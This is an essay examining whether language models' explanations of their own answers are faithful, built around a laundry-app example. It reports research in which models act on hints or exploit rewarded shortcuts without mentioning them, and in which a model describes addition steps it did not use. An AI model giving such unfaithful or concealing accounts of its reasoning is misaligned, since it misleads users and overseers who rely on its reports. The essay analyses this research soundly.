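| I. Internal computation | Activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers) and the causal paths through them | Millions of numbers computed from the photo |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The chain of thought, which is text that the model generates before its answer | Several paragraphs that consider cotton, return to wool and mention the collar |
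| III. Processed reasoning trace | A summary or filtered version, usually from the company that provides the model | "Examined the fabric and compared likely fibres" |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The final text on the screen | "I looked at the texture of the knit" |

Every step down the table can lose or distort information. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a provider's summary may drop the hedging and backtracking in the raw trace, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The final explanation may favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy. In the jumper example, the collar disappears between tiers II and III, and a user who sees only the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

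Even a user who reads the raw chain of thought does not see the model's computation. Li, Ma and colleagues call a reasoning step faithful only if the activations encode its content and this encoding contributes causally to the output. Both conditions are hard to check, as their own experiment shows. In 200 tasks, they asked DeepSeek-14B whether some code had a security flaw. They then fed the model's written reasoning back into it and trained simple classifiers on the resulting activations to detect whether the reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw. The classifiers scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the activations may show only that the model had just read the words.

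Changing the activations gave better evidence. When the researchers neutralised the direction associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests that the encoding affects the answer, although the result was borderline (p = 0.051).

Access to the raw trace doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it, either. Li, Ma and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked them to grade the analysis. The models' majority grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In another test, a monitoring model could detect when a hint had changed an answer, but so could a rule based only on the final answer.

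### Hints that go unmentioned

In the classic test of a chain of thought, researchers add something to the question that is likely to influence the answer. For example, they ask whether 3! equals 3 or 6, then ask again with a note that the suggested answer is 3. If the model switches to 3 and its explanation doesn't mention the suggestion, the explanation has left out the cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models acted on biasing hints that their chain of thought never mentioned. When other researchers cut the chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, the final answer often stayed the same, so it can't have depended much on the missing or altered steps.

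Those results concern older models, but in 2025 Anthropic repeated the hint test with models trained to reason at length before answering. *The Explainability Trap* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post that gives the figures second-hand, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average. In set-ups that rewarded models for exploiting incorrect information, they did so more than 99% of the time but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

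The hint test becomes less useful as models improve, because it only works when the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. If a model ignores every hint, researchers have nothing to measure, but the model's explanations of other answers could still be wrong. The paper quotes Anthropic's admission in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

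In 2025, Anthropic researchers also compared a self-explanation directly with the model's computation, by tracing how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They found that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Readers would have had no reason to doubt this explanation, because the method is valid and gives the right answer. The model had presumably learned the description from the many texts in which people explain addition. It presented a justification of the sum as a report of how it had computed it.

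Finding this out took much more work than asking the model. In the same research, the team examined how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that an internal feature for Texas came before the answer "Austin". To check, they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this kind of intervention as the best available standard, but cautions that the features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original. The answer still changes in the original model.

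### What would have changed the answer?

Anyone can test some self-explanations by running the model again. For example, a model might say, "If the knit had been smoother, I would have said acrylic." Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation because the model describes a change to the input that it says would have led to a different output.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such claims on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of values for two to four features, which came to between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly where its answers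 changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its prediction would be the opposite, and gave it the altered case in a new conversation.

They assessed two properties. A counterfactual is valid if the model's prediction really does change. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it, and the excess distance measures how far it falls short:

excess distance = *d*(original, model's edit) − *d*(original, nearest case with the opposite prediction),

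where *d* is the distance between two cases, scaled so that 1 is the width of the dataset.

When the models weren't asked for a small edit, their counterfactuals were usually valid but uninformative, because they changed the input far more than necessary. o3's were always valid, but on heart disease their excess distance averaged 0.50, half the width of the dataset. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases.

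When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, average validity, the share of edits that changed the prediction, fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the models found a smallest possible edit in only 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9%, and the more capable models had no clear advantage. A user who followed such advice would often get the same prediction.

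*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a failure in tests like this may come from the model's instability rather than a false explanation. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and even removing a comma can change its output. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked for this by rewording the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings, so instability explains few of the failures in that model. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

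A model can also state a general rule and then break it. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) studied this with pictures in *When to Call an Apple Red*, so their experiment is the closest to the jumper. They coloured between 0% and 100% of the object's pixels in black-and-white drawings. They asked five models what share of an object must be a given colour for it to count as that colour, and also asked them to name the object's colour. In one example, GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50%, described an apple as "predominantly white", and still answered "red".

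For objects with a strong usual colour, such as apples, GPT-5-mini in nearly 60% of cases broke its own stated rule about what share of the pixels must be coloured. All five models called most of these objects coloured when only 20% of the pixels had the usual colour. When the drawing had no colour at all, four of the models still named a colour in 15–25% of cases, though Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The models could estimate the coloured share accurately, so misjudging it wasn't the cause. They answered according to the object's usual colour instead of their stated rules. Those rules also varied, with Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rising from 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones.

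Nemitz and colleagues contrast this with 173 people, whom they consider faithful to their rules. At the start, people set an average threshold of 60%, but in practice they switched to naming the colour at about 33%. The researchers attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a surface is coloured. That is plausible, especially since people's thresholds and decisions were correlated, but the contrast with the models depends on this explanation, because by the raw percentages people broke their rules too. The firmer difference is that an object's usual colour affected the models but not the people.

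### Reasons that aren't enough to determine the answer

An explanation can mention something that really did affect the answer and still omit most of what the answer depended on. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, therefore test written explanations for sufficiency, that is, whether the stated reasons are enough on their own. Unlike a list of features, a sentence has no fixed set of features to keep, so Nguyen and colleagues use the model itself:

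1. The model answers a question about an input.
2. It explains the answer.
3. It receives the explanation and writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. It answers the original question for each alternative, and the researchers compare these outputs with the original one.

Suppose a model explains an answer as "wool, because of the ribbed knit". If it also describes a dozen other garments as having a ribbed knit, but identifies half of them as acrylic, then the ribbed knit wasn't enough to determine its answer.

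Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the result can depend on which inputs the test includes. If a model gives different outputs for inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one mix of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the laundry model relies entirely on the brand label, and every ribbed jumper in the shop's photos has one. "Ribbed knit" then predicts the model's output perfectly on those photos, but not on photos from users' bedrooms, where some jumpers have lost their labels. A high score on shop photos would therefore be weak evidence that the explanation predicts the model's output when people use the app.

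The explanations were generally insufficient, even though the model wrote the alternatives itself. That should have favoured it, since the alternatives reflect its own assumptions about what inputs are likely. Sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy, so a larger or more accurate model won't necessarily give fuller explanations. The models' activations contained information that predicted which explanations would score highest and lowest, which could help developers filter out bad ones.

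*Walk the Talk?* (2025) approaches the same problem by changing concepts in a question, finding which ones most affect the answer, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions them. In tests on three models and two question sets, it finds plausible but unfaithful explanations, and warns that these can make users overconfident in the model's decisions.

### Self-explanations as predictions

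An incomplete explanation may still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will respond to similar inputs. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on questions about health, business and ethics. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer to a related question, both with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. The related questions came from real datasets and, apart from those about moral dilemmas, differed from the originals in at most two features.

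Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removes 30% of their errors.

All 18 models had a positive average, between 11.0% and 36.5%, which is evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models behave. But the average was only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were also "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them.

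One of these came from GPT-5.2, in a dilemma about a car. Continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the stated principle predicted that it would continue. Both choices fit the simpler rule of sparing the women, which the explanation didn't mention.

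Randomness in the model's answers explains some of the missing predictive value, but not most of it. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for observers who read its explanations.

The predictors in that study were all language models, and people seem to benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and predicted its answer to a variation, such as "Do some birds fly?" They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

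| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by about 14 correct predictions out of 700, while confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, but accuracy fell on one of the seven types of variation they tested and stayed the same on another. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

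Language models doing the same task gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. So an explanation that helps another language model predict the laundry app's behaviour might do little for the app's user except make them more confident.

### The dispute over privileged access

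Researchers disagree about where the useful information in self-explanations comes from. A model has privileged access if it can draw on information about itself that an outside observer couldn't infer from its inputs and outputs. Without such access, it can only guess at an explanation of its own answer from general knowledge, much as another model would.

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. It adds that asking for an explanation may influence the decision, which makes it hard to separate the two. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a large effect of this kind when they had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide when an assistant should speak up. Without written reasoning, the model interrupted at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, but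 the model missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Because the model decided differently when it wrote out its reasoning, that reasoning can't be used to explain what it does when it answers directly.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then measuring how much each explanation helped the predictors.

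| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the researchers conclude that models benefit from privileged self-knowledge. Some of the advantage may come from the chain of thought, which the model can see when it writes its explanation. But the Gemma 3 models produced no chain of thought and still had an advantage.

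The table also supports the sceptics, because another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors therefore required no self-knowledge. The remaining advantage may not require it either, since a model's explanations and its later answers come from the same weights and will tend to share the same assumptions. If a model has learned that chest pain matters more than age, it may write this in an explanation and act on it in the next case, even if the explanation doesn't draw on any record of how it reached the first answer. Comparing explanations from outside can't settle whether this happens, so several groups have looked for a causal link between a model's internal states and its reports about them.

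### Reports with a traceable cause

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect a concept planted in its activations, working mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For each of nine concepts, such as death, bread or programming, they found a corresponding direction in the model's activations. They added this direction while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The wording of the first exchange was fixed, so the model couldn't work out the answer by rereading it.

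By default, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so it detected almost nothing. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, the researchers could also recover some of the injected concepts. They identified "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

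This is hard to explain as imitation of human talk about introspection, because the text contained no clue to the injected concept. But the ability was erratic. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. The injections also changed Qwen's answers to some unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The signal was much stronger in the later-middle layers than in the final output, so a model could contain evidence of the injection and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it can explain its ordinary decisions.

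Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied decisions closer to ordinary ones. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had five randomly chosen preferences about attributes such as noise and price. The training data contained only the choices and never described the preferences, which the model couldn't guess from common sense because they were random. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight each character gave to each attribute.

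Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. An adviser could therefore make good recommendations long before it could describe its own criteria. The smaller models in the same family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately, and their reports correlated negatively with their choices.

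Atkinson and colleagues count a model's report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded, meaning it arises from the process it describes. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported them, then identified which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in the models that reported more accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the less accurate ones. This suggests that choosing and reporting drew on some of the same learned information.

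Developers can also train models to explain themselves. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models, mainly Qwen3-8B, to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They got the correct replies by running the original model with and without the hint. But training changes a model, so a reply that was true of the original may be false of the trained one. Suppose the original answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The reply in the training data, "it would change from A to B", is now wrong.

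In cases like this, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals of requests. These results required training that also penalised the model for moving too far from its original answers. Without the penalty, its explanations described the original model better than the current one. When the researchers swapped activations between prompts, the changes that shifted an answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Guo, Ruis and colleagues don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking or has complete access to its computation.

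Together, these experiments make it hard to defend the strongest sceptical claim, that a language model's reports can never depend on its internal states. They give weaker support for trusting a self-explanation from an ordinary app, because the researchers planted the states or trained the behaviour themselves and so could check each report against a known answer. The main models were also open models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, and the results varied with the model, the prompt and the stage of training.

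Another approach translates activations into English without asking the model any questions. A natural language autoencoder uses one network to turn an activation into a description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60–80% of the variation in the originals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. For example, "this state occurs with knitwear, and the model is using it to decide on the fibre" might allow an accurate reconstruction because of the word "knitwear", even if the claim about deciding on the fibre is false. Testing that claim would require changing the activation and checking whether the predicted fibre changes.

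### Human introspection

People also give confident explanations that don't match what happened. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and instead explain their judgements using context and general beliefs about how such decisions work. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Johansson and colleagues showed participants photos of two faces and asked which was more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

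*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses these findings to show that a coherent report can be inaccurate. It doesn't claim that people and models produce their reports by the same mechanism, and it also cites work that is less pessimistic about self-reports. A later study of choice blindness found that people's reports drew on both internal evidence and misleading feedback, and relied more on the feedback when the internal evidence was weak. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished between reporting information that someone attended to during a task, which people can often do, and explaining why they reached a decision, which requires further inference.

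The choice-blindness researchers could tell when an explanation was false because they had recorded which face each participant chose. Users of the laundry app can see the output, "wool", but have no record of what led to it.

### "I looked at the texture"

The app's reply suggests that the jumper has a visible texture and that this texture led the model to predict "wool". The user can check the first claim by looking at the photo. The second claim is about the model's internals, and a correct prediction doesn't support it, just as getting the sum right didn't show that Claude Haiku 3.5 had carried the one.

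The developers also cannot rely on evidence from another model. Even a good average in tests of this model would leave open whether the reply is right about this jumper, since some self-explanations mislead every observer. The developers would need tests on their own photos, for instance altering the knit while leaving the label in place, then removing the label while leaving the knit unchanged. If the app still answers "wool" after any change to the knit but stops when the label is removed, the reply is false. If the answer depends on the knit, they can write "The app's answer depends on the texture of the knit", which is a weaker claim about the model's internals than "I looked".

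Without such tests, the app could instead offer a justification, such as "The knit looks ribbed, which is common in wool jumpers." Developers who let the model write its own replies would have to watch for ones like "I could tell from the ribbed knit", which sounds almost the same but claims to report the model's reasoning.

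## Why would a designer leave the model's reasoning out?

Developers who haven't tested how their model recognises wool can't honestly tell users how it does so. Some researchers would leave that explanation out even if the developers had it, because it may not help users, or because users need reasons for the advice rather than an account of how the model produced it. The argument about usefulness began before today's neural networks, with expert systems, in which engineers encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules.

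### Replaying the rules

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, could answer "why" and "how" questions about its own work. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes the traditional method for producing these answers. The program recorded its steps as it ran, then turned an edited version of this record, called a trace, into an explanation. Its reasoning consisted of readable rules, so it could report that reasoning accurately, which a neural network can't do.

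Users still had trouble following such explanations. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, describe this as an important early finding: paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning doesn't make it easy for a person to understand. Suppose a laundry expert system of that period had printed this trace:

- Rule 12: the fibre is wool, so the garment belongs to care group 3.
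- Rule 31: the garment belongs to care group 3 and the machine has no wool cycle, so the method is hand washing.
- Rule 40: the garment belongs to care group 3, so the water is cold.

An engineer who had put wool in the wrong care group could use the trace to find the mistake at once. Wick lists helping developers debug and maintain a system as one of the two main uses of explanation in expert systems. The owner of the jumper would learn nothing about shrinking from the trace. Nobody had put that information in the program, because it could give correct advice without it.

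In 1983, the computer scientist William Swartout tried to supply the missing reasons for an expert system's rules. He used a program to write the system from general principles of its field, and kept a record of the principle behind each rule. Wick calls the resulting explanations excellent, but says the information in them seemed to suit engineers best.

### A second line of explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, proposed treating explanation as a problem of its own, and they developed the idea further in 1992. In this approach, the expert system stays unchanged and reaches its conclusion first. A separate process then uses its own knowledge of the field to build a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. For the jumper, this process could ignore care group 3 and produce "warm water can make wool shrink, so wash it cold".

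Wick compares this with human experts, who can't remember many details of how they solved a problem and so combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as textbook facts. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. He also sees a benefit for the expert system, because if the second process fails to justify a rule that the system learned from experience, the rule may have unnoticed exceptions.

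But Wick describes the second process as reconstructing "plausible connections", which need not be the ones the system used. The sentence about shrinking would sound just as good if an engineer had put wool in care group 3 by mistake and the advice had been right by luck. Barzilay and colleagues also object that the second process has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has already done.

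Swartout and his colleague Johanna Moore took the opposite view. Citing Swartout's earlier work, Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity first on a list of nine requirements, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They reject templates and other text that a programmer writes in advance, because nobody can guarantee that it will still match the program after later changes. For example, if the laundry app's developers lowered the threshold for hand washing from 0.7 to 0.05 but kept "Probably wool" in the template, the app would tell the owner of a jumper with a score of 0.20 that it was probably wool.

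Their framework, the Explainable Expert System (EES), achieved fidelity by giving the expert system itself more knowledge. Developers wrote down facts about the field and strategies for solving problems in it. The framework compiled the working rules from this material and also used it to generate explanations. Moore and Paris give the example of a program that helps people improve their code in the language Lisp. It recommends replacing one command, SETQ, with another, SETF, and plans its explanation as follows:

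1. The program sets itself the goal of getting the user to make the change.
2. To persuade the user, it appeals to a goal they share, which is making the code easier to maintain.
3. Its knowledge base contains many differences between the two commands. It picks the one relevant to maintenance: SETF can assign values to more kinds of variable.
4. Its record of what the user knows doesn't include the term "generalized variable", so it adds a definition.

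The resulting text is a justification, since it gives reasons for the change and leaves out most of the program's internal steps. It is also faithful, because those reasons come from the same knowledge as the working rules. An explanation can therefore be both useful and faithful, but this approach required extra work from developers. Barzilay and colleagues report that developers were slow to adopt frameworks like EES, and suggest that they saw writing such abstract knowledge as a burden that didn't help with the system's main job.

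In 1998, Barzilay and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a second engineer designs a simpler representation just for explanations, and the expert system fills it in while it reasons. In their program for advising on computer security, the working version of "prevents" links a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. The version for explanations links only the defence and the damage it prevents. This is easier to read and needs no second round of reasoning, but it leaves out what could cancel the defence, which an administrator might badly want to know.

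The laundry app can meet the fidelity requirement for its advice by generating the text from the rule it runs. This doesn't work for the step from the photo to "wool", because a neural network doesn't contain written reasons about knitwear that an EES-style explainer could draw on. The developers would have to reconstruct an explanation of that step, test one experimentally, or leave it out.

Sarkar makes a modern version of the argument from usefulness in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does much more than how the language model produced it. This is convincing for formulas, which the user can inspect and try out, but less so for "wool", which the user may be unable to check from a photo. That user could benefit from knowing that the model often makes mistakes when a jumper has no brand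 label. The argument is a good reason to leave out care group 3, but not to leave out a fact like that.

### Claiming no more than the evidence supports

Sarkar also gives honesty as a reason. When someone asks a language model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. If this second run has no access to information about how the model produced the first answer, such as its activations, the explanation can't reflect that process. Asking for both the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, but in his view it doesn't solve the problem. He therefore calls such explanations "exoplanations", from "exogenous", and contrasts them with "mechanismal" explanations, which researchers derive from the model itself with methods such as SHAP.

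He illustrates the danger with two New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief in 2023 citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. The example doesn't quite fit, because the lawyers asked about the cases and not about ChatGPT's reasoning, but it does show how a second confident answer can make the first seem safer. He considers it a dark pattern, or deceptive design, to present an exoplanation as an explanation to someone who expects a real one.

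Sarkar proposes that the system state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. The laundry app could reply: "This app can't tell you how it identified the fibre. A ribbed knit is common in wool jumpers, but many acrylic ones have it too." The second sentence gives the user one reason to believe the answer and one to doubt it.

His argument is weaker as a claim about what is possible. It depends on the model having no access to its earlier processing, but more recent experiments have found some self-reports that do depend on internal states. He is also too generous to explanations based on the model's mechanism, since a SHAP chart can mislead readers even though it is computed from the model. Whether a company can honestly publish an account depends on the evidence that it is right, wherever it came from.

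Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, works out what evidence different claims require. The paper is about language models as accounts of human decisions, such as why people choose one gamble over another. Suppose a language model predicts these choices accurately and adds that people were avoiding losses. Wang separates three claims:

- Prediction: the model captures what people choose. Accuracy on new choices supports this.
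- Rationale: the model can write a sensible account of a choice. Readers' or experts' judgements of the account support this.
- Explanation: the account identifies what actually produced or shaped the choice. This needs evidence that links the account to that source.

Accurate predictions and sensible rationales are not enough to support the third claim, because a system could predict the choice correctly and then attach a familiar psychological explanation to it. Researchers who want to claim an explanation have to specify what it identifies, such as sensitivity to losses, and then find a test that such a system would fail. For example, they could change the point from which people count gains and losses, and check whether choices change as the explanation predicts. They should also limit the claim to the kinds of choice and people they tested. Wang's general rule is to credit a model with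 the strongest claim that its evidence warrants.

Applying this rule to a system's account of itself is an extension of Wang's argument. Wang even warns that an account can be faithful to a model's own computation without being right about the human decision. But the same confusion can arise when the account is about the model:

| Claim | What the laundry app might print | What the developers would need |
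|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Wool (82%)" | A record of accuracy and calibration on similar photos |
| Rationale | "A ribbed knit is common in wool jumpers" | Readers or textile experts who find this sensible |
| Explanation | "The app recognised wool from the ribbed knit" | Tests that change the knit and the label separately |

Developers should have the first kind of evidence before they print a percentage, and the second is easy to get. If they have nothing more, the rule tells them to leave out the third sentence. (Wang's standard for rationales is too low for an app that gives advice, though. A reason can seem sensible to everyone who reads it and still be false, so the developers should also check that it is true.)

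Wang considers the objection that an explanation is whatever helps a user understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang accepts this for text aimed at users, but not as evidence for the stronger scientific claim. Another objection is that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. Wang replies that this is a reason for caution, since psychologists don't treat those accounts as direct evidence of what caused the decisions either.

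A bigger problem for a designer who wants to leave the reasoning out is that the rule doesn't always support doing so. Honesty is a reason to omit only untested accounts of the model's reasoning. If the developers run the tests and find that the app relies on the brand label, they can honestly print that.

### Reasons for the recipient

A third argument, which would apply even if the developers knew exactly how the model worked, is that explaining a decision doesn't necessarily justify it. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as an account of the process that led to a decision, and a justification as reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person affected. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was below a threshold. This explains the refusal,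 but the applicant may still ask why the threshold is fair. The bank could justify it by explaining that the threshold protects people from debts they can't afford, and by offering another product or a new assessment when their income changes.

Tajouri and colleagues base their account on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman. They take from Habermas several ways to defend a decision: showing that it is technically sound, citing a legal or social norm, appealing to values the recipient shares, or holding a discussion in which both sides exchange arguments. They take from Perelman the idea that an argument succeeds only if its audience agrees with it after careful thought. A justification can even appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design.

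They apply this to Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. The platform's technical help concentrates on how its matching algorithm works, but applicants want advice on which courses to apply for. Officials also point out that the system is legal. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute this, but they believe good students deserve a place on the course of their choice. Accurate information about the algorithm and the law therefore fails to persuade them.

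The same case contains evidence that applicants want to know about the process. Universities use different criteria, and some select students by hand while others use their own algorithms. Tajouri and colleagues cite a 2020 parliamentary report in which applicants found this variety opaque, and add that a lack of information about the methods makes the problem worse. An applicant could reasonably want both an acceptable reason for the rejection and the truth about how the university decided.

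Acceptance is also a doubtful goal, because people can accept bad reasons. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) set a standard that doesn't depend on persuading the recipient. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John gives blood to get a free test for a contagious disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

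Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods such as SHAP are meant to provide something like motivating reasons but don't. A justification only has to provide normative reasons, which it can do. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it, and compare it to paracetamol, which doctors and patients trust although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. But people trust paracetamol because of decades of use and evidence that it is effective. The comparison supports leaving out the mechanism only if the developers have comparable evidence that the system works, and a well-written reason can't replace that evidence.

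Babic and colleagues also compare a justification with a trial judge's written opinion. An appeals court in the United States considers whether the stated reasons are sound, not whether the judge, say a former prosecutor, was secretly inclined to favour the police. The comparison suits the laundry app's rule quite well, because the developers wrote the reason down and anyone can dispute it, but it suits a language model that invents a new reason for every jumper less well. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justifications, which they see as a matter of human moral reasoning.

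### A good reason with a bad cause

In a footnote, Babic and colleagues admit an exception to their comparison. If the trial judge had taken a bribe, the appeals court would want to know, however good the written opinion was. This exception is more important than its placement suggests. A bribe doesn't make the written reasons any less sound, but it shows that the judge's decisions don't depend on them, so the next opinion may defend a bad decision just as skilfully.

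Another of their examples is a simple, transparent algorithm for managing organ donation queues that weighs legitimate factors appropriately but also makes a fair allocation less likely for anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust in it, but it also shows that understanding an algorithm can expose its faults. If this one were opaque, a patient with a red sports car could receive a respectable justification about medical need and never find out that the car mattered.

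Tajouri and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a company's software rejects job applicants who live outside a particular wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it wants to hire local people and support the local economy, but its real motive may be to exclude people from poorer or ethnically diverse areas. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that a justification can be strategic in this way, with reasons the recipient will accept used instead of the true ones.

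Someone could test the company's reason without looking inside the software by comparing its decisions on two equally qualified applicants who each live 3 km from the office, one in the wealthy neighbourhood and one in a poorer district. If the software rejects only the second, distance can't be the reason. But this test requires many decisions and someone with access to them, and a rejected applicant sees only their own letter, which gives a reasonable explanation. And if every home near the office is in the wealthy neighbourhood, the software could apply the stated reason consistently and still exclude the same people.

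Babic and colleagues therefore want people to examine the outcomes of a decision process as well as its stated reasons. In one example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The hospital's justification holds if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's method often fails to detect illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, someone has to investigate how the hospital identifies the sickest patients, so a serious attempt to justify a decision can require examining what caused it.

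For the laundry app, the brand label would be a bad basis for advice. "Wool can shrink, so wash it cold" is equally sound whether or not the app relies on the label, so the developers will never discover the problem from the justification.

### A model that people can read

Babic and colleagues also report an objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 for replacing opaque models with simple ones that people can understand. For instance, if a bank could use a short scoring formula, it could give the formula itself as the explanation instead of inventing one or giving none.

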